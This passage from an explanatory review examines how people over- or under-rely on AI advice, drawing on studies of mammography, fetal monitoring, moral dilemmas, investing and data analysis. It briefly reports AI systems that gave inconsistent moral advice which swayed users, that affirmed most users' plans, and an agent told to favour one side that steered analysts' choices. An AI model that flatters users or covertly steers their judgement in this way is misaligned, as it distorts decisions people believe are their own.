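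When the AI was wrong, clinicians who saw its estimate made the same mistake 62% of the time, compared with 58% for clinicians who didn't see it. The AI therefore seems to have added only about 4 percentage points, which could be chance, although the usual definition of overreliance would count the full 62%. Clinicians and the AI both use the baseline heart rate and how far the rate rises and falls, so a trace that misleads one will often mislead the other.

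Underreliance lowered accuracy more than overreliance did. The AI alone was right on about 70% of the traces, and when clinicians who saw its estimate disagreed with it, the AI was right two times in three. They would have scored better by copying it. However, the researchers counted any estimated risk above 50% as a prediction of low pH, and an estimate of 55% is hardly a firm suggestion. The AI had also been validated on the database that supplied the traces, so it may do worse elsewhere. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Obstetrics* (2026) describes such systems as only moderately accurate and not yet in routine use.

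The design may also have distorted the comparison. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) warn that switching help on and off from case to case can bias the result, because people carry habits from one case to the next. A clinician who had learned from the AI which features matter might then read unaided traces better, making the AI's benefit look smaller than it was.

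Clinicians' scores also varied less with the AI, with the standard deviation falling from 12.0 to 8.2 points. Unlike in the labelling experiments, a blood test shows that accuracy rose along with agreement.

Better predictions don't necessarily lead to healthier babies, though. Ben M'Barek and colleagues (2026) cite the INFANT trial, which tested an older computerised system on over 47,000 women in labour. Babies had bad outcomes about equally often with and without it (relative risk 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25). Critics attribute this result to the trial's design, the system's accuracy and the staff's lack of training.

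### Deliberately wrong mammogram ratings

The best-known evidence that medical readers accept an AI's errors comes from an experiment with a pretend AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The pretend AI suggested a rating for each one. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

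| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the system's suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists resisted it better than the others but still misread more than half of the mammograms. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow the system when it suggested too high a category.

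Nobody rated the mammograms without advice, so these figures don't show how much wrong advice lowered accuracy, though they are often read that way. Part of the gap presumably comes from right suggestions raising accuracy. If the inexperienced group would have rated 65% correctly alone, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 45 points, not 60. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that the ratings had no consequences for patients. The experiment established that wrong advice can mislead specialists, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

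### When experience helps

Later studies that also tested readers without AI differ on whether experience protects against wrong suggestions. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulges in brain arteries, with and without an AI. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and 7 of 30 with them. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. With so few readers in each group, one unusually cautious person could change the pattern, but it resembles the one Dratsch and colleagues found.

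Experience offered much less protection when the AI missed a cancer. In *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), ten British screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience read 60 mammograms alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI. For the 14 cancers the AI missed, the median share that readers found fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. Eye-tracking showed slightly fewer fixations per second on these images. An earlier eye-tracking study, described in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, suggests a reason. Radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas it had flagged and less on the rest of the breast.

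Oddly, the same readers did better on the AI's false alarms, correctly clearing 39% of those healthy women with the AI, against 21% without it. The AI displayed any area that it scored at 10 or more out of 100, so some "false alarms" may have reassured readers by showing a low score. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) shows one healthy woman's mammogram on which the highest score was 35. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when they worked alone, but only two did with the AI. The readers may also have become less inclined to recall anyone by the second round, which would lower both their detection rate and their own false alarms. The experiment can't rule this out because everyone read without the AI first.

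Some tools may even make highly skilled readers perform worse. *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an older study of 50 mammogram readers in which the six most skilled found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection.

How much experience helps probably depends on whether the reader has something to inspect. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave four radiologists mammograms already marked by an AI or by another radiologist. The radiologists removed the AI's mark from 63% of harmless large calcifications, which are easy to recognise, but from only 21% of benign masses, which can look like cancer. Across AI and human first readers, they reversed 193 of 394 false alarms but found only 20 of 52 missed cancers. A false mark shows the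 reader where the mistake is, but a missed cancer has no mark, so the reader has to search the whole breast.

Sossavi and colleagues also found that the radiologists corrected a wrong first reading more readily when the AI had made it, mostly by removing false alarms. Sánchez describes another experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Specialists do follow bad advice, but they don't seem to defer to it more when it comes from a machine.

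### Cancers found and missed in screening

Laboratory tests with planted errors can't show whether patients would be better off without the AI. The Swedish MASAI trial tested this by randomly assigning almost 106,000 women to ordinary screening by two radiologists or to screening with an AI. The AI helped decide whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and supported them in finding cancers. Early in 2026 it was the only randomised trial of AI-supported breast screening to have reported results, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

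Screening with the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Cancers missed at screening could still appear later, so the final analysis counted interval cancers over two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI may have made no difference, but it is unlikely to have raised the rate by 20%, the most the researchers had decided to tolerate. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with the AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

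The increase in cancers found (1.4 per 1,000) was much larger than the fall in interval cancers (0.2 per 1,000). Many of the remaining extra cancers would presumably have been caught at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

### Better on average, with errors still accepted

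MASAI and the eye-tracking study can both be right. Suppose radiologists working alone find 70% of cancers. An AI's marks raise that rate to 80% for the cancers it flags, but false reassurance lowers it to 40% for the cancers it misses.

| | AI misses 10 of 100 cancers | AI misses 35 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Found among those the AI flags | 72 of 90 | 52 of 65 |
| Found among those the AI misses | 4 of 10 | 14 of 35 |
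| Total found with the AI | 76 | 66 |
| Total found without it | 70 | 70 |

The radiologists behave identically in both columns, but they find six more cancers overall with the better AI and four fewer with the worse one. The researchers chose the cases in Taib's test set so that the AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers, or 35%. Such a test shows how readers respond to an error, but its overall score is a poor guide to performance in a clinic where errors are rarer.

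More generally, if the AI is right in a share q of cases, the change in accuracy is:

change = q × (gain when the AI is right) − (1 − q) × (loss when it is wrong)

For the heart traces, q is about 0.7, the gain is about 11 points and the loss is about 4, so the calculated rise is between 6 and 7 points, close to the observed 7.4.

An average gain can also conceal harm to some women. In the first column, the AI helps radiologists find nine cancers they would have missed and causes them to miss three they would have found. Those three women would have been better off with ordinary screening. No one can identify such women from MASAI's data, because each woman in the trial had only one kind of screening.

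### Scoring deference after the outcome

Once patients' outcomes are known, researchers can separate helpful deference to AI from harmful deference. Warren, Venton and colleagues did something close to this with mammograms from about 45,600 women whose health they could follow for 39 months. An AI replaced the second reader, and a pair of experienced readers made the final decision where local rules required it.

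The pairs of readers overruled the AI on 93 women who turned out to have cancer. Screening at the time had detected 13 of these cancers, 28 appeared before the next round, and 52 were found at that round. These decisions involved less underreliance than hindsight suggests. In 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the cancer's location, the AI had marked the wrong place. The readers were right to reject those marks, even though recalling the women might have led to an earlier diagnosis.

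The pairs also had good reason to be sceptical. Their decisions spared about 3,900 healthy women an unnecessary recall, but missed about 117 cancers that the AI or the first human reader had flagged. Whether avoiding 33 false alarms is worth delaying one diagnosis depends on values, so more follow-up can't settle it.

It is hard to judge whether readers were right to dismiss an AI's flags until follow-up is complete. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), senior readers reviewed 1,345 mammograms that an AI had flagged for an additional look. They recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. The study treats the quick dismissal of the other 1,290 as a sign that readers could assess the AI critically. That may be right, but it takes years to learn how many of those women also had cancer.

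In mammography, false alarms can come to light sooner than missed cancers. A woman whom readers recall has tests within weeks, while a woman they clear may wait until the next screening round. A hospital that scored its readers after three months would learn about their false alarms but very little about the cancers they had missed. In labour, acting on a warning can change the outcome. If an AI predicts a dangerous lack of oxygen and the doctor delivers the baby early, a normal blood test might mean that the warning was wrong or that early delivery prevented the problem.

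Luck matters less when we judge reliance by outcomes over many cases. Across tens of thousands of mammograms, a habit of wrongly clearing women will show up as extra cancers among those cleared. Having a thousand more people read the remark about Phipps, however, would show only how popular each label is.

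## Moral dilemmas and investments, where people distrust the AI and follow it

None of the experiments so far let people choose a human adviser instead of an AI. When researchers offer that choice, or just ask about it, most people say they prefer a human, especially on questions of feeling or taste. Taken at face value, this suggests that people should underrely on AI in interpretive tasks, turning down suggestions they would have done well to accept.

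### Why one would expect too little reliance

The best-known evidence of this distrust is Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019). *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* found that people trusted and used algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective than for those that seemed objective. Someone might accept a computer's forecast of a flight delay, for instance, but not its choice of a partner. The six online studies included four lab experiments, with more than 1,400 people in all, and two field studies that reached more than 56,000.

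One of the field studies used adverts for dating advice from an algorithm. According to Boston University's summary of *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, people were more likely to click on the advert when it presented quantifiable data as the best way to choose whom to date. Because only the description of the task changed, this is stronger evidence than a comparison of tasks such as dating and finance, which differ in many ways besides how subjective they seem.

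In a summary article, *Let the Machine Decide*, Castelo and colleagues explain that people think machines share human logic but lack emotion. People therefore expect an algorithm to do badly at tasks where they would use feeling or intuition themselves. Making an algorithm seem more human in its emotions increased its use for subjective tasks. Today's chatbots express sympathy fluently, so the aversion may be weaker now than in 2019.

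Other researchers have found algorithm appreciation, a greater willingness to follow advice when it comes from an algorithm. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* describes a meta-analysis that offers one explanation for the conflicting findings. People strongly prefer human advice when they have to decide whether to follow it, but consider AI advice equally valid when they only evaluate it as bystanders. For example, people rate a health plan from an AI as highly as one from a human, but are more likely to adopt the human's.

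A click on an advert shows only that someone is interested in getting advice. Other researchers have directly tested what people do after reading the advice.

### ChatGPT on the trolley problem

In a standard moral dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In the "switch" version, someone can hit a switch to divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge. Most people approve of hitting the switch and disapprove of pushing the stranger, but philosophers defend both answers to both versions.

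For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl repeatedly asked ChatGPT, two weeks after its release in 2022, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They varied the wording slightly each time, and its answers sometimes supported the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it. They kept three answers on each side and showed one at random to each of 1,851 US residents, who then judged one of two such dilemmas. Some participants were told that the answer came from ChatGPT, while others read the same text attributed to "a moral advisor".

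The study randomised which side the answer argued for, as in the farm trial. In both dilemmas, people were more likely to approve of the sacrifice when the answer argued for it, whether it was attributed to ChatGPT or to a moral advisor (p < 0.001 in each case). In the bridge dilemma, the answer attributed to a moral advisor changed which side the majority took. Naming ChatGPT as the source made no significant difference to the effect, though it may have weakened it slightly in the bridge dilemma (p = 0.054).

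The size of the effect is less certain, because Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 people (41%) who could afterwards identify both the adviser and the advice. They had planned this, and it makes sense to study people who took in what they read. But people may remember advice better when they agree with it. Suppose the advice influences nobody, and half of all participants favour the sacrifice. If 60% of people remember advice that matches their view and 40% remember advice that doesn't, then among those left in the analysis, 60% of people advised to make the sacrifice will favour it, compared with 40% of those advised against it. The analysis would show a gap of 20 percentage points even though the advice had no influence. Selective memory probably doesn't explain the whole result, but it could have inflated the effect.

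When Krügel and colleagues asked people whether they would have made the same judgement without the advice, 80% said they would. This doesn't by itself show that anyone was mistaken, because the advice may have changed only the judgements of the other 20%.

The better evidence is in what people thought they would have decided alone. Since chance determined which answer each person read, the two groups' unaided judgements should have been about the same on average. Instead, people who had read an argument for the sacrifice more often said they would have favoured it anyway. In the bridge dilemma, people partly allowed for the influence of the "moral advisor", but the gap between the groups did not shrink significantly when the adviser was ChatGPT. Like the analysts who seldom mentioned the agent when they explained their choices, they seem to have taken its position for their own. (People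 who remembered only the advice they agreed with would produce this pattern too, so it shares the weakness of the main result.)

Participants were more likely to suspect that the advice had influenced others than that it had influenced them. While 80% said they would have made the same judgement without advice, only 67% thought the other participants would have, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others.

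In a follow-up, *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) ran two studies with 1,925 people and found that ChatGPT's advice influenced both moral and non-moral decisions much as expert advice did. But judgements based on negative emotions were especially resistant, and advice to take a small reward immediately had no effect. People who were more afraid of being wrong were more easily influenced, by experts and AI alike, but this was unrelated to how much they trusted AI.

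### Investing with an adviser one wouldn't have chosen

Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's in London, asked people whether they wanted a human or an AI adviser, then assigned them one at random. Their three experiments, with over 1,250 participants, appeared in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* in 2026. Antipov (2026) reports in *Ненавидите нейросети?*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, that participants chose how much to invest, with real money to win or lose, saw their adviser's recommendation, and could then change the amount. Most had said they would prefer a human, but they followed the AI's advice about as much as a human's.

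An earlier poster, *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023), describes two experiments of this design, with 138 and 578 people, which may be two of the three. Participants made 32 investments each in one experiment and 26 each in the other. In the smaller experiment, the average weight of advice was 0.43, so people typically moved a little under halfway toward the recommendation.

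Participants mildly preferred human advisers, averaging 57 on a scale where 0 meant a strong preference for an AI adviser, 50 indifference and 100 a strong preference for a human. Many therefore had little distrust of AI to overcome. But people who strongly preferred one kind of adviser gave its advice more weight. Musso (2024), in an abstract also titled *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, repeats this finding for all 716 participants combined.

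Similar averages can hide such differences. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 55 prefer human advice and 45 prefer AI advice. Each person gives a weight of 0.5 to advice from the source they prefer and 0.3 to advice from the other. The average weight is then 0.41 for human advice and 0.39 for AI advice, which looks like indifference even though everyone gives less weight to the source they like less.

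Antipov reports a more direct test from the 2026 experiments, in which people who trusted AI less were more likely to want a human adviser but were no less influenced by the AI's recommendations. This supports the researchers' warning that scepticism about AI doesn't protect people from being steered by it. Musso and Kappes didn't test whether the advice was good, so the result doesn't show that anyone invested badly. How much to invest also depends partly on how much risk a person is willing to take, so two people could sensibly respond differently to the same recommendation.

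*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports an even wider gap between choice and behaviour. In three incentivised experiments with 1,176 people, participants followed investment recommendations more often when they came from ChatGPT than from a financial professional, and were more satisfied with them. Yet when participants could choose their adviser, most picked the professional. The paper's explanation is that people are unsure what AI can do until they see its recommendations. Letting participants track their investments' performance weakened the AI's advantage, apparently because gains and losses distracted them from the quality of the advice.

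### Liking the advice without following it

People can also follow AI advice more than their attitudes toward it suggest. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which people were asked how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. If a participant won the lottery, the researchers would split the prize as that person had decided. Some participants discussed the question in a live chat with GPT-5.5, others discussed it with another participant, and a control group had no discussion. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

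| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.8 | £28.3 | £30.4 |
| Adviser's words per conversation | 525 | 64.5 | – |
| Adviser suggested an amount | 64% | 33% | – |
| Average amount suggested | £36.7 | £35.9 | – |
| Adviser affirmed the person's plan | 87% | 47% | – |

People rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by about nine-tenths of a standard deviation or more on each. Donations didn't differ significantly, but a meaningful difference is still possible, because the results are compatible with people donating anywhere from about £10 less to £1 more with AI advice than with no advice.

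The AI may have had little effect on donations because it rarely pushed people away from their own plans. When Maier and colleagues asked the same model directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation it suggested much smaller amounts, close to those the human advisers suggested. Participants had stated a provisional amount before the chat, and the AI seems to have adapted to their views. The farm agent, by contrast, had instructions to favour one side and usually spoke first, while the trolley answers were fixed texts that couldn't adapt. An AI that mostly agrees with people won't shift their average decision, although it may make them less likely to reconsider.

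A model's answers in isolation therefore poorly predict which option it will favor as an adviser. If a study finds no change in the average decision, people may have ignored the AI, or the AI may have deferred to them.

### Keeping an answer but doubting it

Advice can also affect people who reject it. In a 2026 experiment in *Decision Support Systems*, Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School had 440 people play a money-sharing game. According to *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026), each participant had a short conversation with another player and decided how much money to give them. The participant then predicted how much the other player had given in return and rated their confidence in that prediction. After seeing an estimate labelled as an AI's, they made a final prediction and rated their confidence again. The researchers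 had made up the estimate themselves, setting it above or below the participant's first prediction.

Confidence was lower after the advice, and it fell more among people who rejected the advice. Someone who kept their original prediction would have a weight of advice of zero, so the usual measure would not capture this effect. Losing some confidence is reasonable when a possibly well-informed source disagrees, but it might do harm later, for example if a reader who was right about one ambiguous case follows wrong advice on the next.

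However, the participants who rejected the advice probably started out more confident, and their confidence may have fallen more because it had more room to fall. Among participants whose confidence matched their accuracy, 14% of those with high confidence moved toward the estimate, compared with 48% of those with low confidence. People who give unusually high ratings also tend to give lower ones the second time they are asked, with or without advice. The experiment had no group without advice, so we can't tell how much of the drop the advice caused.

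In the film experiments, people with AI advice were far more confident than people without it. This is compatible with the result of the money-sharing game. Many film participants had no answer of their own, and the AI gave them one. In the money-sharing game, everybody had already made a prediction, and the supposed AI always contradicted it.

### Choosing an adviser and using advice

Much of the apparent conflict between aversion to AI advice and deference to it comes from treating two questions as one. When people are asked whom they would rather consult, they compare an AI with a human. Once they have seen an AI's recommendation, the alternative is usually no advice at all, so they may follow it even if they would have preferred a human's.

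Until people see the advice, they can also judge an adviser only by its reputation, and many doubt that a machine can understand feelings. Once they see the recommendation, they can judge it directly, and chatbots write persuasively. Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026) describes a study in which people felt more positively about an AI's ethical advice after seeing how good it could be. Antipov reports that Musso and Kappes similarly think people may dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with the particular advice it gives.

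If this is right, aversion mainly affects whether people open an AI tool, and gives little protection when software shows its suggestion automatically, as in the labelling experiments. A company's staff might rarely consult an optional chatbot about difficult judgement calls but readily accept the suggestions built into their other software.

Some results don't fit this explanation, which predicts that the preference for humans should fade where people have to act on advice. The meta-analysis found the preference in those cases, and its example is adopting a health plan, not just choosing whom to ask. The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* describes two studies with health care and finance scenarios, in which people moved their judgements further toward a human expert's advice than toward an AI's. In a dissertation at the London School of Economics,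 Corin Roberts found that 384 people making investment decisions gave more weight to advice labelled as human.

The choice of human may explain some of this. In the Erb Institute's account, people moved toward the AI about equally in both scenarios, but further toward the human expert in health care than in finance. They also said they trusted medical professionals more than financial ones. The size of the "aversion" therefore depended on how much people trusted the human expert, and it would probably be larger when an AI is compared with a doctor than with an adviser whom people know only as human.

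Roberts's participants preferred human advice only when the advice was to invest less than they had planned. The stakes did not change how much weight they gave the AI's advice, although the meta-analysis found people more receptive to AI when little was at stake. Given such varied results, "about equally" is a fair description of Musso and Kappes's experiments but not a general rule.

The behavioural experiments also do not refute Castelo and colleagues' central claim, which compares subjective tasks with objective ones. Krügel and colleagues showed that people follow an AI on a moral dilemma, and Musso and Kappes showed that they follow one on investments. But neither study included a matched question with a plainly objective answer, where people might have followed the AI even more.

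## Whether deference is stronger in interpretive tasks

Most studies of AI advice, including the experiments on moral dilemmas and investments, use only one kind of task, so comparing tasks usually means comparing different studies. The table lists the main cases, roughly in order of how soon people could check the AI's suggestion.

| Task | When people could check | Participants | Measure | Result |
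|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bat-and-ball puzzles | Within seconds | 359 people online | Wrong answers followed after consulting the chatbot | 80% |
| Mazes | After tracing a route | 340 people online | Change in overreliance on hard mazes when the AI's route was highlighted | −1.74 (log-odds) |
| Facts from news articles | After reading the article, if they had it | 162 people | Wrong answers accepted | 26% with the article, 60% with an AI explanation |
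| Film details | Not during the survey | 853 people online | Right answers, with no money at stake | 27% without AI, 7% with it |
| Fetal heart traces | After the birth | 211 clinicians | Same mistake as the AI when it was wrong | 58% without AI, 62% with it |
| Mammograms | After further tests, or years later | 10 screening readers | Cancers found among those the AI missed | 71% without AI, 39% with it |
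| Investments | Partly, from later returns | 138 people | Average weight of advice | 0.43 |
| Community remarks | Never | Crowdworkers | GPT-4's labels that a majority also gave | 40% without AI, 81–87% with it |
| Farm analysis | Never | 50 analysts | Choices that matched the agent's random lean | 86% (50% by chance) |
| Trolley dilemmas | Never | 767 US residents | Approval of the sacrifice | Higher after advice in favour |

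### Why the percentages can't be ranked

The farm analysts' 86% is among the highest figures in the table, but it is weak evidence that deference is strongest where there is no right answer. Chance alone would produce 50% in the analysts' case, the puzzles' 80% includes people who would have made the same mistake unaided, and the figures for the community remarks describe majority votes, not individual readers.

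A fairer comparison is the share of right answers that people lost when the AI was wrong. Four of the tasks allow this calculation. Clinicians reading fetal heart traces lost about a tenth (their accuracy fell from 42% to 38%). The loss was about 30% on the puzzles, 45% on the cancers the AI had missed and 74% on the film details. The losses didn't consistently rise with the difficulty of checking. Clinicians can't check a prediction until the baby is born, yet they lost a smaller share than people solving puzzles they could check in seconds.

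The farm analysts' task had no right answers, but coin flips decided about 72 of every 100 choices, which is close to the loss of right answers on film details. Even these adjusted figures therefore provide no evidence that people defer more on a question of interpretation than on a fact they can't look up.

The studies also don't rule out stronger deference in interpretive tasks, because they differ in too many other ways. The AI was right on 80% of the mazes, half of the puzzles and almost none of the film questions. The clinicians learned after every trace whether they had been right, so they could adjust how much they relied on the AI. The analysts had no such feedback and were new to farming. The stakes ranged from nothing to a few cents to a professional's reputation.

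### Comparisons within a study

In some studies, the same AI's suggestions were harder to check for some participants or items than for others. People accepted more wrong exits from a maze when the AI gave its route as written directions than when it highlighted the route. Radiologists dismissed fewer of the AI's false marks on benign masses than on easily recognised calcifications. This suggests that people defer more when mistakes are harder to see, but all of these questions had right answers.

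In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether people and an AI together could do better than either alone on a wider range of questions. The 1,886 questions came from nine sources and included fact lookups, graduate-level science, long stories and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. For one test, they selected 191 questions on which the AI, GPT-5-mini, had been least confident and showed 46 people its two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. They report the main results for 122 of those questions.

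People adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. The 61% includes some right answers, because Xu and colleagues counted the AI as wrong when its most common answer over 20 attempts was wrong, even if one of the two suggestions was right. When the AI was counted as wrong, 22% of the adopted suggestions were right, so people adopted a wrong answer in about 48% of those cases (61% × 78%).

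Xu and colleagues describe this as overreliance, but the suggestions don't seem to have lowered accuracy. On questions the AI got wrong, people without suggestions were right 19% of the time and people with them 25%, a difference that could be due to chance. On questions it got right, suggestions raised accuracy from 44% to 61%. Many people who adopted a wrong suggestion would presumably have given a different wrong answer without it. Both groups could search the web and use other AI tools, so people without suggestions may have had some AI help too.

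The paper doesn't give adoption rates by type of task. It describes 15 questions on which both suggestions were wrong and most people answered correctly only if they hadn't seen the suggestions. Eight of these were fact lookups, which people could have checked with a web search. The others included questions about humour and about which films are alike. On another five fact lookups, most people answered correctly despite two wrong suggestions. In BIG-Bench, a varied collection of reasoning questions, the suggestions misled most people on five questions but not on seven others. If anything, wrong suggestions misled people more often on checkable facts, but there are far too few questions to establish a difference. Even the questions about humour had an official answer, because the researchers chose only questions whose answers they could verify.

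Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, instead varied which tasks the AI failed. They had 577 US adults watch an AI try to draw ten diagrams. It made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids did not clearly differ between participants who saw the AI fail on easy diagrams (23 cents) and those who saw it fail on hard ones (25 cents).

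Everyone could see the errors, so the experiment doesn't test whether people defer more when they can't check. But it shows that visible errors make people less willing to rely on an AI. Someone who uses an AI to label ambiguous remarks rarely sees a clear error, so they have less reason to become wary.

### The experiment still missing

A direct test could ask participants two questions about the same restaurant review: a factual one, such as whether the writer waited more than an hour, and an interpretive one, such as whether the review is positive overall. Everyone would read the review once, and only half could then reopen it. The AI would suggest one of two answers, chosen at random for each participant. The researchers would choose questions on which people split about evenly when they had no AI suggestion and could not reopen the review, so that the suggestion could change about as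 many answers on one question as on the other.

An experiment could ask people a factual and an interpretive question about a text they had read but could no longer consult, with an AI suggesting an answer to each. If people followed the AI equally often on both questions, their inability to check the answers would be enough to explain their deference on the interpretive one. If they followed it more on the interpretive question, the lack of a single right answer would seem to matter too. Letting people reopen the text should reduce deference mainly on the factual question, because the text would settle only that answer. The closed-text and open-text versions would each need a group without AI, since access to the text also changes what people would answer alone.

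Such an experiment is feasible. If each person answered one question without consulting the text, researchers would need about 3,100 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in deference between the two questions. The film experiments recruited about that many.

### Is it a mistake to follow the AI?

Even a clear result wouldn't settle whether people were doing anything wrong. Herdağdelen and colleagues note that the usual concept of overreliance assumes that decisions have a ground truth.

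An analyst who measures productivity by yield per hectare because the agent recommended it has made no error if no competent colleague could call that choice wrong. Analysts also follow textbooks, conventions and senior colleagues when choosing measures, and deliberating at length between two sound ones takes time they could use to look for real mistakes. If every analyst accepted the same default, their results would be easier to compare.

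But one sound method may suit a decision better than another. *From More to Better* (2026), a paper on digital experiments, describes a hypothetical case in which two agents analyse the same experiment with equal skill but use different populations or time periods. Both analyses may be correct, but they answer slightly different questions, and the organisation has to work out which one matters for its decision. Similarly, an analyst who accepts the agent's measure of productivity without asking what the cooperative needs has skipped part of the job, even though an answer key wouldn't reveal the omission.

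The board never defined productivity, so the analysts had no way to know which measure it needed. That excuses their choice of measure, but they could still have told the board that the result depended on it.

This exchange concerns one analyst and one choice. Other objections to deference apply even if every choice is sound.

### Sixteen possible analyses

Homogenisation is the loss of variety when many people adopt the same AI's answers. If teams in the farm trial made each of the four choices independently and were equally likely to pick either of two options, about 6% (1 in 16) would produce any particular analysis. If every team's AI favoured the same options and teams followed it 86% of the time, about 55% (0.86⁴) would produce the analysis it favoured.

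| | Even, independent choices | Shared lean, followed 86% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| A team produces the AI's preferred analysis | 6% | 55% |
| A team differs from it on at most one choice | 31% | 90% |
| Two teams produce the same analysis | 6% | 33% |
| Three teams all produce the same analysis | 0.4% | 17% |

With the shared lean, a board would receive three identical analyses about one time in six, even if nothing about the problem favoured their approach. The chance would be only 1 in 256 if there were no shared lean, so a board that received three identical analyses could reasonably suspect that something about the problem favoured that approach.

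The calculation assumes, among other things, that unassisted teams choose evenly between options. They probably don't, because analysts share training and habits. If 70% of unassisted teams would choose the same option at each decision, 24% would produce the most common analysis rather than 6%, so the calculation exaggerates the AI's effect.

A team's four choices are also unlikely to be independent, since some teams will follow the AI more readily than others. If 86% of teams always followed it and the rest never did, 86% would produce its preferred analysis. If no team departed from its advice more than once, 44% would. The 55% figure lies between these limits.

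The 55% figure also assumes that the agent's lean is the same for everyone. Without an assigned lean, the farm agent made its usual choices in 91% of runs. Allowing for the other 9% could lower the figure to about 50%. The calculation also assumes that people follow an agent's ordinary defaults as readily as they followed the assigned leans, which the trial didn't test.

Different teams may also use different models. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) found that AI analysts given the same data and hypothesis reached sharply different conclusions, and on one task even disagreed about whether an effect was positive or negative. The results depended heavily on the model and the persona researchers gave it. This is compatible with the farm agent's 91%, because an agent can be consistent from run to run and still disagree with other agents. AI could therefore preserve or even increase variety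 if teams used a wide range of models and instructions, but teams will lose variety if most use the same popular product with its default settings.

Less variety is sometimes harmless. Clinicians' scores on the heart traces became more alike with AI, and their average accuracy rose. A board that wants one competent analysis also loses little if other boards receive similar ones. Less variety matters most when people treat agreement between teams as evidence, as researchers do when they repeat a study. IT之家 reports that Herdağdelen and colleagues fear that shared leanings could make reviews of AI safety less independent.

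### Hidden authorship

An expert who defers to an agent can mislead readers without lying, because readers assume that a recommendation the expert signs reflects the expert's own judgement. Turner worries that an analysis can look sound while depending heavily on choices its author barely considered. If the farm board asked why an analyst had used yield per hectare, the analyst might repeat the agent's argument, and the board might think it came from the analyst's experience.

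However, experts misjudged what had influenced them long before they had AI agents, so readers already had reason to doubt experts' accounts of how they reached their recommendations. An article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers altered the prices on property listings. Estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience anchored on those prices as heavily as students did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their own judgement.

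That weakens the claim that AI has created a new problem, but an AI's influence may still be harder to correct. Misleading listing prices differ from house to house, so some of the errors they cause will cancel out across a market. If many analysts adopt the same model's interpretation and present it as their own, their errors won't cancel out, and readers won't know that the analysts had a common source.

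### Weaker oversight

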